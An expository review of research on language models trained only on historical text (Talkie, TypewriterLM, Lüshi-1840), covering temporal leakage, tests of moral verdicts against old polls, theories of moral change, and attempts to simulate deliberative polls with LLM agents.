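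Editors' notes cause a similar problem. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a Chinese model on works written before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, but this rule confused the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it predicted the next name, which came into use in 1851.

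Liu then re-dated the books and removed passages that mentioned later people or events. Even so, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and at least four whole books appear to date from after 1840. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this material. A model can therefore pass tests of its cutoff even when its training text includes later writing.

Modern attitudes can also enter a model through the tuning that makes it answer questions. Talkie learned to converse from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias of the period, but its developers then used a modern language model to rate its answers and trained it to produce answers that rated higher. Those ratings may favor modern attitudes as well as clear replies.

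Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM. They limited nearly all the answers in its tuning data to words from the old passage each answer draws on, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the first 1,000 questions for such answers, and people checked them. TypewriterLM learned from these pairs to write questions for more old answers, which produced 287,860 further pairs. This method protects the answers better than the questions, which can still carry modern ideas about what is worth asking.

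Luo and colleagues warn that the model may also have absorbed social values from after 1913, which are hard to detect. A researcher can spot a leaked date when it appears in the model's output. To tell whether the output shows more sympathy for divorce than writers of 1913 had, the researcher would first have to establish what those writers thought.

### Testing the cutoff with 2,344 events

To check the cutoffs, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They first measured how surprising each event was to a model. Their measure is

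bits per byte = −ln P / (ln 2 × B)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the description and year of the event, and B is the length of that text in bytes, or roughly its number of characters. The less the model expects the text, the higher the score.

For the untuned TypewriterLM, the average rose from 1.24 for events up to its cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. Talkie's rose from 1.14 to 1.61. Averages for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat over the same three centuries. The history models' scores started to rise shortly before the cutoff, so the measure doesn't identify the exact cutoff year. Liu found a similar early rise with Lüshi-1840, whose surprise scores for historical records began to increase in the decades before 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of its later training text stop in 1820.

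In the second test, the models had to explain each event and say when it happened. The researchers removed descriptions that contained a year, along with events that a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, couldn't identify. That left 1,744 questions. Under the strict rule, an answer needed the right year and at least one correct fact that wasn't in the question. The looser rule required only the fact.

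| Tuned model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (larger tuning set) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low figures after the cutoff are only limited evidence against leakage, because TypewriterLM rarely recalls even events from before the cutoff. If leaked text covered 2% of later events as thoroughly as the intended text covers earlier ones, the model would pass the strict test on about 0.1% of later events, which matches the observed rate.

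Talkie also correctly names the US president of 1936, six years after its cutoff, as Luo and colleagues note, citing its developers' report. This could have been a lucky guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. However, in one run Talkie also dated the start of Roosevelt's New Deal to 1933 and said that Congress had passed a bill to begin it, so it was probably trained on some later text.

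### A model without a fixed year

A cutoff sets the latest date of the training text, but the model's answers may reflect a much earlier period. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when Talkie was asked 100 times what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. In one reply the president was James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him.

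The conversational texts used to tune Talkie include an etiquette book from 1859, so the tuning may have made its answers to moral questions closer to mid-Victorian views than to those of 1930. If so, a researcher who takes the answers as the views of 1930 could mistake shifts in opinion between 1860 and 1930 for change after 1930.

### Twelve moral questions

The most direct evidence on Talkie's moral views comes from Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a leading model from earlier in 2026, on 12 subjects:

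- paid work for married women, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- the death penalty, the spanking of children and police permits for buying guns
- sex before marriage, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and the employment of an openly gay teacher

The researchers drew the questions from two pools of old poll questions. The first held about 420 wordings, most of them from Gallup's archive for 1935 to 1969. For the second, they took one question from each subject category in the General Social Survey, choosing the one on which opinion had moved most since it was first asked. They then dropped questions that a model with a 1930 cutoff couldn't understand and those that asked for a fact or a prediction. The wording also had to make sense both in 1930 and today, and leave the moral judgment to the model. From the remaining 41, they chose eight Gallup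 questions and four from the General Social Survey.

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as one about a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support the household. The model completed the sentence with a one-word verdict, then generated a reason in response to a second prompt. The researchers repeated this 25 times per question and generally used the side that came up most often. Talkie's verdict on the death penalty for murder was "justifiable". Its verdict on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful", which is closer to a prediction than to a moral verdict, and the reason it generated was that racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage.

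Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. This is little evidence of how much morality has changed overall, because the researchers sought contested subjects and drew part of the set from questions on which opinion had moved furthest. They also limited GPT-5.5 to a positive or negative verdict, because in 94 of 300 early attempts it commented on the question instead of answering it.

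Yakura and colleagues then compared Talkie's verdicts with the earliest poll result for each of the eight Gallup questions. Talkie's verdict matched the majority view on five. Excluding abortion, where the 1962 poll asked about a specific case but Talkie's sentence was general, it matched on five of seven. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time.

Yakura and colleagues take agreement with the Gallup polls only as evidence about the model's "voice". They don't treat the comparison as a test against opinion in 1930, because no survey from before Talkie's cutoff covers these subjects. Gallup asked the questions between 1936 and 1969. Where Talkie disagrees with a 1969 poll, it may have been wrong about 1930, or opinion may have changed in the 39 years between.

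It's also unclear which version of Talkie they tested, because one appendix says the model had no instruction tuning and another calls it instruction-tuned. The difference matters because a modern model judged the tuned version's answers during training.

In the experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain each predicted one model's verdicts and talked with it. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to think that people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago. They often pointed out in these conversations that Talkie's answers supported equality in general but judged particular groups harshly. Someone in reflective equilibrium would have to resolve that conflict, but a model that continues the text of its period can reproduce both views because writers of the period published both.

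### Speaking for a particular writer

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test of whether a model can answer questions as people in the past would have. The test has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, and each question specifies a time and a kind of writer. One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. The real answer gives the credit to Indians, while a wrong answer, taken from an 1882 colonial government report, gives it to Macaulay. A general idea of what "people in the past" thought isn't enough to choose between the two.

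The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the real answer and to several wrong ones, and they also had models write their own answers. Talkie did best on the first measure. On questions that call for a short passage by a particular kind of writer, the untuned version gave the real answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its web-trained twin. Since the twins differ mainly in their training text, this is good evidence that old text helps.

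The results were very different when the models wrote their own answers. On a scale where real passages from the period average 90, the tuned Talkie scored 32.9 on these questions, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scored 71.4. When GPT-5.4 received the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer, its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it was using the social context.

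GPT-6 Astra also matched the requested date more closely. On average, a program that estimates when text was written dated Astra's prose four years later than the question required, and Talkie's nearly 13 years later. These results weaken the 2025 conclusion that prompting a modern model doesn't work, at least for style. That conclusion was based on GPT-4o, which was off by 79 years on the new benchmark.

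But Underwood and colleagues found that modern models still exaggerate whatever in the past departs from present social norms, for example by making female characters too pious. This is especially a problem for research on moral change, because a model that makes the people of 1880 more prudish than they were will overstate how much attitudes have changed since then.

The researchers suggest a study that would come close to measuring moral change. It would take advice from a 1910 conduct book and track how the probability a model assigns to it varies with the date, country and type of text given in the prompt. The type of text could matter because behaviour that conduct books condemned may already have been ordinary in novels. The researchers conclude that no model they tested is good enough yet to be a firm basis for this study.

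### A model of texts is not a model of minds

Some behavioural scientists hope that history language models will reproduce the mentality of past populations. Underwood and colleagues reply that a model of texts may not model the minds of the people who wrote them. People leave things out when they write for publication, and may defend in print a rule they break in private. Res Obscura makes a similar point about chatbots that play Abraham Lincoln. The chatbots have no access to the inner lives of the people whose words they learned from, so they answer questions about Lincoln's private reasoning on emancipation with historical fiction.

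Talkie also reflects who got into print. When it was asked about its age, home and profession 70 times for Res Obscura, it usually described itself as a man, surprisingly often from London, with an occupation such as physician or journalist. Göttlich and colleagues report a related argument from a workshop on these models, that which archives survive and are digitized depends on power as well as chance. Yakura and colleagues therefore describe Talkie as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, rather than of what "people in 1930" believed.

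This objection seriously weakens the claim that Talkie can stand in for a 1930 opinion poll. It matters less for a study of moral arguments, because people who wanted to change others' minds often published their arguments. A history language model may therefore be a better record of the reasons people gave than of how many people accepted them.

### Forecasting moral change from a cutoff

History language models make it possible to run the test that earlier sections found missing. Researchers could train a model on text up to a certain year, ask it which moral views will change, and score its answers against later polls. A sound version would need several safeguards:

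1. The cutoff should fall after regular polling began, so that the forecast has a measured starting point. Gallup's questions begin in 1935, which rules out Talkie but not the versions of Ranke-4B that end in 1939 and 1946.
2. The researchers should choose questions without looking at whether opinion later moved. The General Social Survey questions in *Time Machine Experiments* would fail this condition.
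3. The model should estimate opinion at the cutoff as well as later opinion, so that the researchers can score the change it predicts.
4. A modern twin should answer the same prompts. It has learned what happened, so if it can't say which views changed, the prompts are too poor to reveal what either model has learned.
5. The forecast should beat the persistence baseline, a trend line where earlier polls exist, and a forecast that all opinion will move in the same direction.

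The third safeguard addresses cases where a model forecasts later opinion accurately but misjudges how much opinion changed. In an invented example, 15% of the public accepted a practice at the cutoff and 30% did twenty years later, while 30% of published writers accepted it all along. A model that learned the writers' views might estimate public acceptance at 30% in the cutoff year and 32% twenty years later. Its later estimate is off by only 2 points, but it predicted a rise of 2 points when the real rise was 15.

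The uniform forecast in the fifth safeguard could be hard to beat. If opinion became more accepting on 14 of 20 questions, forecasting more acceptance every time would be right 70% of the time without distinguishing between the questions. A forecaster with a 70% chance of being right on each question would get 18 or more right about 4% of the time. With so few questions, a model would need a nearly perfect score to show that it predicts better than the uniform forecast.

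Getting a forecast out of the model may also be difficult. Text from the 1930s contains few opinion polls, so percentages given by a model trained only on that text may mean little. The *Chronologic* results suggest using the probabilities the model assigns to sentences instead. Researchers could compare the probability of a sentence saying that people will approve of a practice in 1970 with the probability of the same sentence about the 1930s. They could then check whether opinion moved most on the practices with the largest gaps.

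Models with recent cutoffs would avoid some of these problems. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) provides models with monthly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, a period with many polls. They have up to 4 billion parameters and perform nearly as well as other models of their size on several benchmarks. But the time between cutoff and outcome is about a decade at most, and opinion on many moral questions hardly changes in that time.

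None of the history-model studies described above reports running this test on moral opinion, though another group may have done so. Luo and colleagues list retrospective forecasting as a direction for future research. Göttlich and colleagues describe a workshop that included plans to forecast elections with time-limited models, which would apply the same design to a subject with clearer outcomes.

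A successful forecast would not show how the model made it. Text from 1939 contains both signs of which way opinion was moving and arguments by people who wanted to change it. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suggest comparing models trained with and without a particular group of writers, such as the novelists who criticized conventional marriage around 1900. Researchers could test a forecast in the same way, by removing the published arguments for a change from the training text but keeping the news reports and statistics that show the trend in opinion. If the forecast stayed just as good, the model had probably continued a surface trend. If it got much worse, the arguments had helped to predict the change, although they might have done so only because reformers write more when opinion is already moving toward their views.

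## Why moral opinion changed, and whether reasons drove it

A correct forecast of moral change is evidence about what people would endorse on reflection only if opinion tends to move toward those views. If better arguments changed people's minds, a model that predicts the change may have learned something about what they would endorse. But a forecast could be just as accurate when the change had other causes, and it would then not be evidence about reflection.

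### Change without anyone changing their mind

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). Opinion can shift like this because many people are persuaded, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

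The invented drift from 70% to 55% over twenty years could happen even if nobody ever changed their mind. Suppose adults fall into three equal-sized age groups.

| Age at the start | Call the act wrong at the start | Call it wrong twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| 60–79 | 85% | (died) |
| 40–59 | 70% | 70% |
| 20–39 | 55% | 55% |
| Under 20 | (not yet adults) | 40% |
| All adults | 70% | 55% |

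The figure for a third of the population has fallen from 85% to 40%, which lowers the average by 15 points. The same drop would occur if all three groups had started at 70% and 15 in every 100 people had changed their minds. A model that has learned only the national percentages can't distinguish these two histories.

In this example, about one adult in 60 is replaced each year. Even if everyone who died had condemned the act and every new adult accepted it, replacement would shift opinion by less than 2 percentage points a year. Any faster change requires people to change their minds.

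Replacement also does not explain why the youngest group starts at 40%. Its members may have heard good arguments at school, or picked up the view from friends and television without considering any argument.

### How often adults change their minds for good

To find out whether individuals change, researchers need panel surveys, in which they interview the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which each person was interviewed three times over four years. They analysed 183 items on attitudes and behaviour, comparing two models of how a person's answers develop.

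In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change lasts until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, and their answers vary around it. Suppose someone opposes a policy in 2008 and supports it in 2010. The first model predicts support again in 2012, while the second gives the 2008 answer as much weight as the 2010 one. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two in one equation:

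E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, and φ is the relative weight of the second answer in predicting the third. It equals 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and would be 0 if people answered at random.

For 75 of the 183 items, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change, and for most items φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. A question on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape had one of the higher values, 0.62. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If these changes had all been temporary, about half of those people (129) would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The researchers count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample,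 as evidence of lasting change.

That count is probably too low, because some of the 129 may also have changed for good. If x people changed for good and half the others repeated their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147. This gives x = 37, or 1.6% of the sample, so lasting change is still rare by this estimate.

But rare changes can shift a population's opinion substantially if they mostly go in one direction. The invented country's opinion drifts by 1.5 points every two years, roughly the time between interviews. If 1.6% of adults permanently changed their minds in that time, all in the same direction, they would account for the whole drift. The method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone's answers equally, because α absorbs it. Errors in recording people's views also push φ towards 0.5. The results therefore show that individuals rarely make lasting changes relative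 to one another, but they don't show that persuasion is unimportant.

There were clear exceptions, including all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change. Age made a consistent difference on 22 items, and on most of these, lasting change was more common among younger people. For example, the evidence of lasting change on whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die disappeared after age 30. But older people changed more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Changes in public behaviour, such as going to church or switching parties, also tended to last, perhaps because new friends and formal membership help maintain them.

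Support for legal marijuana rose substantially in the same era as support for same-sex marriage, but individuals' views on marijuana showed much less change that lasted. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that support for legal marijuana rose mainly because younger generations replaced older ones, while many people changed their minds about same-sex marriage. Similar trends in national opinion can therefore have different causes.

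Other researchers think adults change more than this. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that attitudes look stable in short panels, but that longer panels show them changing after major life events. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* says that American moral opinion has moved too fast for generational differences to explain. Baldassarri and Park, in *Was There a Culture War?*, found that Democrats and Republicans have both adopted more progressive moral views, with Democrats moving first. Generational replacement within each party could also produce that pattern, so it isn't enough to show that individual adults changed their minds.

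### Whether the better-supported position wins

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues argue that the available arguments determine the long-run direction of moral opinion. They start from the finding that nearly everyone gives weight to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives. An argument from fairness, for example, can therefore persuade both liberals and conservatives. Over many conversations, the position better supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty should gain ground in both groups.

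A 2019 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. In the researchers' example of rapid change, opinion on same-sex marriage shifted quickly because the arguments for it appeal to fairness, while those against it appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because both sides have strong arguments of kinds that are widely accepted.

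Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, describe how they measure this. Participants answer a yes-or-no moral question, then see a list of general arguments such as "someone acts unfairly". They tick the ones that justify their own answer and, separately, the ones they expect the other side to use. The argument advantage of a position M is

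AA(M) = (1/K) Σₖ [pₖ(M) − pₖ(not M)]

where pₖ is the share of participants who ticked argument k for that side, and K is the number of arguments of the widely accepted kinds. Suppose there are three such arguments. If 60% tick the first for M and 20% tick it against, while the figures are 30% and 40% for the second and 50% and 20% for the third, the advantage is (0.4 − 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1.

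In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) measured 98 opinions from the General Social Survey and got nearly the same scores whether the raters were men or women, young or old, or supporters or opponents of the opinion.

The scores also fit past trends well. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) compared them with the survey's trends on 35 policies and found a correlation of 0.79. Support for legal abortion whenever the woman wants it, a position with an argument advantage, rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018. Support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries, a position with an argument disadvantage, fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018. Both changes were slow enough that generational replacement could have produced them.

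Part of this correlation may come from how the survey words its policies. Some are liberal and some conservative, so a measure that only identified the liberal side would separate most policies with rising support from those with falling support. Suppose half the policies are liberal, with positive scores and rising support, and the other half are their mirror image. If the average size of the scores and trends in each half is a third larger than their standard deviation, the overall correlation would be 0.64 even if the size of the advantage were unrelated to the speed of change. Rewording every policy to state the liberal side and recalculating the correlation would show how much the arguments add beyond identifying that side.

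### A forecast made before the answers came in

Strimling and colleagues also made a real forecast, which the studies of language models and moral opinion described earlier did not. They calculated the yearly change in support for a position, in logits, as α + β × AA, where AA is the position's argument advantage and the logit of a share y is log[y/(1 − y)]. They estimated α at about 0 and β at about 0.24 from earlier trends. A position with an advantage of 0.2 would therefore gain 0.048 logits a year, rising from 50% to about 59% support in eight years.

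They first tested the method on known results, then registered predictions for the next General Social Survey, which the pandemic delayed until 2021. The table gives each forecast's typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Forecast | 2018, from opinion data up to 2010 (63 items) | 2021 (60 items) | 2021, without 14 items |
|---|---|---|---|
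| No change | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Past trend continues | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Argument advantage | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The 2018 test's apparent success may partly reflect a human version of temporal leakage, because the people who rated the arguments had lived through much of the change. Someone who has heard the winning side's case for years may tick more reasons for it.

The 2021 forecast is much better protected, and it beat the persistence baseline by a small but statistically significant margin. It only tied with the trend line until the researchers removed 14 items on subjects such as police violence and free speech for racists. They thought the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol had moved opinion on these items, but they had not planned the exclusion and chose the items after seeing the results. The survey had also switched from in-person interviews to mainly online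 answers, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent change in opinion may reflect who replied.

The argument-based forecast got the direction of change right for 68% of the 60 items, and the trend line for 60%. Strimling and colleagues compare this with guessing, which would get 50%. A baseline that is harder to beat would forecast that every opinion moves in the liberal direction. Their theory predicts nearly the same thing, because the positions with an argument advantage are usually the liberal ones.

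People rated the arguments in all these tests. A language model could rate arguments on thousands of issues cheaply, but hindsight would affect a modern model's ratings even more than people's. A history language model might do better, if it can follow the task. It could rate the arguments for and against a practice as writers before the cutoff presented them, and researchers could then check whether the ratings predict later polls.

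### Kinds of argument and good arguments

Even a perfect fit would not show that people changed their minds for good reasons. The measure records whether a position has arguments of a widely accepted kind, not whether those arguments are sound, so a false claim that a practice harms children counts as much as a true one.

People may also choose a side first and then look for a widely acceptable argument to defend it. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports a study by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues in which people often used harm-based arguments strategically when debating women's control over their own bodies. If people do this, the argument advantage could predict the trend without having caused it.

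Gay rights is the best case for both persuasion and the argument-based account, but opinion may also have changed because voters followed their party leaders. Kiley and Vaisey had expected lasting change on this issue because party leaders, including President Obama, came out in favour of same-sex marriage during the years they studied. A voter who followed Obama and a voter who was convinced by the argument from fairness would give the same answers in a panel survey. Strimling himself says that good arguments aren't enough and that people must also be discussing the question, according to Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective*. Leaders may have prompted the discussion in which the arguments then persuaded people.

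Reasons could still play a role even though most people over 30 hardly change their moral opinions. Eriksson and colleagues assume that young people start from the older generation's current opinions, then discuss moral questions and change their minds more often than they will later in life. If so, arguments could drive much of the change between generations. Surveys of adults can't test this well, because much of the change would happen before the respondents are first interviewed.

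### Whether the direction is evidence of improvement

Philosophers disagree about whether the long-run direction of moral opinion is evidence that the later views are better. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Michael Huemer argues that it is. Over several centuries, societies with very different traditions have turned against slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest, and have extended rights to women and minorities. Huemer thinks the best explanation for this convergence is that liberal values are objectively correct and people are gradually discovering this. On his account, a few people see past the biases of their time and become reformers, and others slowly follow.

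If Huemer is right, a model that has learned the trend has learned something about moral truth, and its forecasts may indicate what people would accept on reflection. But his evidence is a broad movement over centuries, which gives much less support to a twenty-year forecast on a single question, where fashion or a popular politician could matter more than any discovery.

Debunkers reply that other causes explain the convergence just as well. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy shapes its values. In his account, farming societies needed hierarchy and came to see it as right, while industrial societies do better with more equality. Rich countries could also have produced convergence by spreading their values through conquest, trade and film. In that case, agreement among a hundred countries would mostly reflect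 the spread of one opinion rather than independent discoveries. Conformity could speed up the process, because people who privately doubt the new view may keep quiet once it seems to be winning.

The debunking argument is that these causes would have produced today's values whether or not those values were correct, so people's holding them is no evidence for them. A model could then forecast moral change accurately by tracking income, influence and imitation, but its forecasts would carry no information about reflection. Wealth and reasons aren't always competing explanations, though. A richer society can afford schools and newspapers, and people who aren't afraid of hunger may find it easier to consider a stranger's interests. Eriksson and colleagues themselves suggest that rising prosperity after industrialization may have started the process in which arguments from harm and fairness win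 people over.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell take a position between these two in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They accept that real progress has occurred, especially in extending moral concern to outsiders, but argue that it depends on favourable conditions. People evolved to be more inclusive when they are safe and have enough, and more hostile to outsiders when they perceive threats such as disease or competition for resources. If such threats return, or if leaders persuade people that they have, moral concern can shrink again.

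On this view, a model that continues the trend has learned what happened under favourable conditions, and it will be wrong when those conditions end. Researchers could test for this by asking the model for forecasts under different assumptions, such as twenty years of peace or a long epidemic that people blame on foreigners. A model that gives the same forecast in both cases has probably learned only the trend. One that predicts less tolerance after the epidemic has learned more about causes, but its forecast wouldn't show that people would endorse the less tolerant view on reflection.

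### The case of eugenics

The history of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, shows how badly a trend in moral opinion can mislead. In 1907, Indiana passed the first law that allowed compulsory sterilization, and more than 30 states eventually had one. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in 1927. In a 1937 poll by *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of respondents favoured sterilizing people they called "mental defectives". American institutions sterilized more than 60,000 people under these laws. Opinion later turned against the practice, and several states have apologized.

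Someone who extended the trend in 1925 would have predicted the growth of support for eugenics quite well, judging by the 1937 poll, although most people now regard eugenics as a serious wrong. Huemer could answer that eugenics was a short departure from a much longer trend, but nobody in 1925 could have used its later collapse to recognize that. The episode fits Buchanan and Powell's account more easily, since advocates of eugenics described poor and disabled people as a threat to the nation's health and finances.

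The argument-based account might not have done better. Supporters of sterilization appealed to harm, claiming it would spare children suffering and relieve the public of a burden. Opponents could appeal to liberty and fairness, but many of the best known were Catholics who relied heavily on religious authority. Nobody measured the argument advantage at the time, and it could have favoured either side.

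The case for sterilization depended on false claims about heredity, such as that poverty and crime are mostly inherited. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan had criticized such claims in print by 1925, so a model trained only on text up to 1930 could have learned both that support was growing and some of the reasons to reject it. Researchers could ask such a model how many people will support sterilization in 1937, and how many would support it if they learned that the claims about heredity were false. If the model represents people's reasons, its second figure should be much lower, even while it correctly predicts that support will grow.

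## Predicting what people conclude after deliberating

For present-day questions, researchers can compare a model's predictions with the results of deliberation studies, which are the closest measurable proxy for what people would endorse on reflection. Nobody can check a model's estimate of how Americans in 1937 would have judged sterilization if they had known that the claims about heredity were false.

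### How a deliberative poll works

The best-known method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe it as follows:

1. The organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens.
2. They give the participants balanced briefing material.
3. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and put questions to competing experts.
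4. The organizers survey them again.

Opinion may also change because of the news, so many organizers survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. If support for a proposal goes from P₁ to P₂ among participants and from C₁ to C₂ in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberation is

(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

In an invented example, support falls from 60% to 45% among participants and from 60% to 58% in the control group, so the effect of deliberation is −13 percentage points.

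In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same questionnaires, according to the event's executive summary, *America in One Room*.

Some opinions changed a lot. About four in five Republicans agreed before the weekend that undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the country legally, but only about two in five agreed afterward. The share of participants who thought American democracy was working well rose from about 30% to 60%. Fishkin told Salon (*Civil discourse over "civil war"*, 2019) that the control group "didn't change appreciably at all on the issues".

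These were mainly policy questions, though some, such as how to treat people who entered the country illegally, are partly moral.

### Simulating a deliberative poll

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model can predict how people's moral verdicts change in a deliberative poll. The nearest test is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The real panel answered before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session.

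The researchers used each of six models to simulate 498 citizens. Each simulated citizen, or agent, had the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of one real respondent. The agents chose a side, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, chose again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

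| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-6-sol, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude-Haiku-5.5 (range) | 28.7–51.4% | 34.0–41.0% | 30.6–49.1% |

With every model, the agents ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The models missed the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points. The persistence baseline, which repeats the panel's first answer, missed by 2.2 points. Part of the models' error came from the agents' starting opinions, which already differed from the panel's. But the agents' opinions also moved by up to 18 points during the discussion, while the panel's hardly moved.

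Temporal leakage doesn't explain these results, because it should have brought the models closer to the real panel. When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel. A model can therefore give the correct outcome of a deliberation when asked and still fail to reproduce it by role-playing the participants.

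The test had several limits. Jang and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the short debates lacked the experts and moderators of the real session. The score also leaves out people who had not yet chosen a side, and helping them decide may have been one of the main effects of the real event. The researchers also simulated citizens one at a time. In Gong and colleagues' work on American surveys, that method did worse than asking for percentages. But asking for percentages wouldn't have been a fair test here, because the models had already learned the poll's outcome.

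### Whether simulated citizens respond to arguments

Jang and colleagues also ran debates on policy questions from two Korean surveys, using groups of six agents with three on each side. Over three rounds, 35 to 50% of the agents changed sides, and the agents responded more and more to what others had said. Two other models rated the transcripts as respectful and increasingly reciprocal.

The researchers then repeated the debates with a "sealed monologue" control, in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. For five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same split as in the original debates, so most of the apparent persuasion didn't require anyone else's arguments. Some of it didn't require speaking either, since repeating the survey alone changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers.

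In a further test, each reactor agent received an argument against its current position. The researchers varied only the argument's stated source. When they presented it as something the agent itself had said earlier, 81 to 93% of agents switched sides. With every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source.

A good transcript doesn't show that the arguments caused agents to change sides. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well on most measures of discussion quality as groups in which many did. A reader could easily mistake the transcripts for evidence of reflection because they contain reasons for both sides, replies and changes of mind.

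### Moral arguments and changed verdicts

A simpler task is to predict how one person's verdict changes after one argument. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment that could supply data for testing this. Participants judged two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill several people. In one, they can divert it so that it kills one person instead, and in the other, they can stop it by pushing someone off a footbridge. Participants then read a language model's argument against their verdict, and more than 30% reversed that verdict completely.

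The experiment measured the model's influence on people rather than its ability to predict them. It had no group that read arguments by humans, so it can't show whether the model was unusually persuasive. To test prediction, researchers could give a second model each person's first verdict and the counterargument, and ask whether that person will reverse. A forecast that nobody reverses would be right for a little under 70% of participants, so the second model would have to do better than that.

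*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) has models debate moral dilemmas with one another, using personas that differ in age, personality and other traits. Its main results use GPT-4o. Before any debate, most of the models blamed the narrator of a dilemma more than people did, with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the exception. Comparing the models' first verdicts with people's is useful, but testing whether models can predict what people conclude after deliberating also requires people to hear the same arguments and judge the case again.

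Hewitt and colleagues come closer to a comparison with real deliberation. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout or Grok 4), typically for 10 minutes. Three quarters of the participants discussed proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest talked about travel, as a control. The 65 proposals were on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the design of chatbots.

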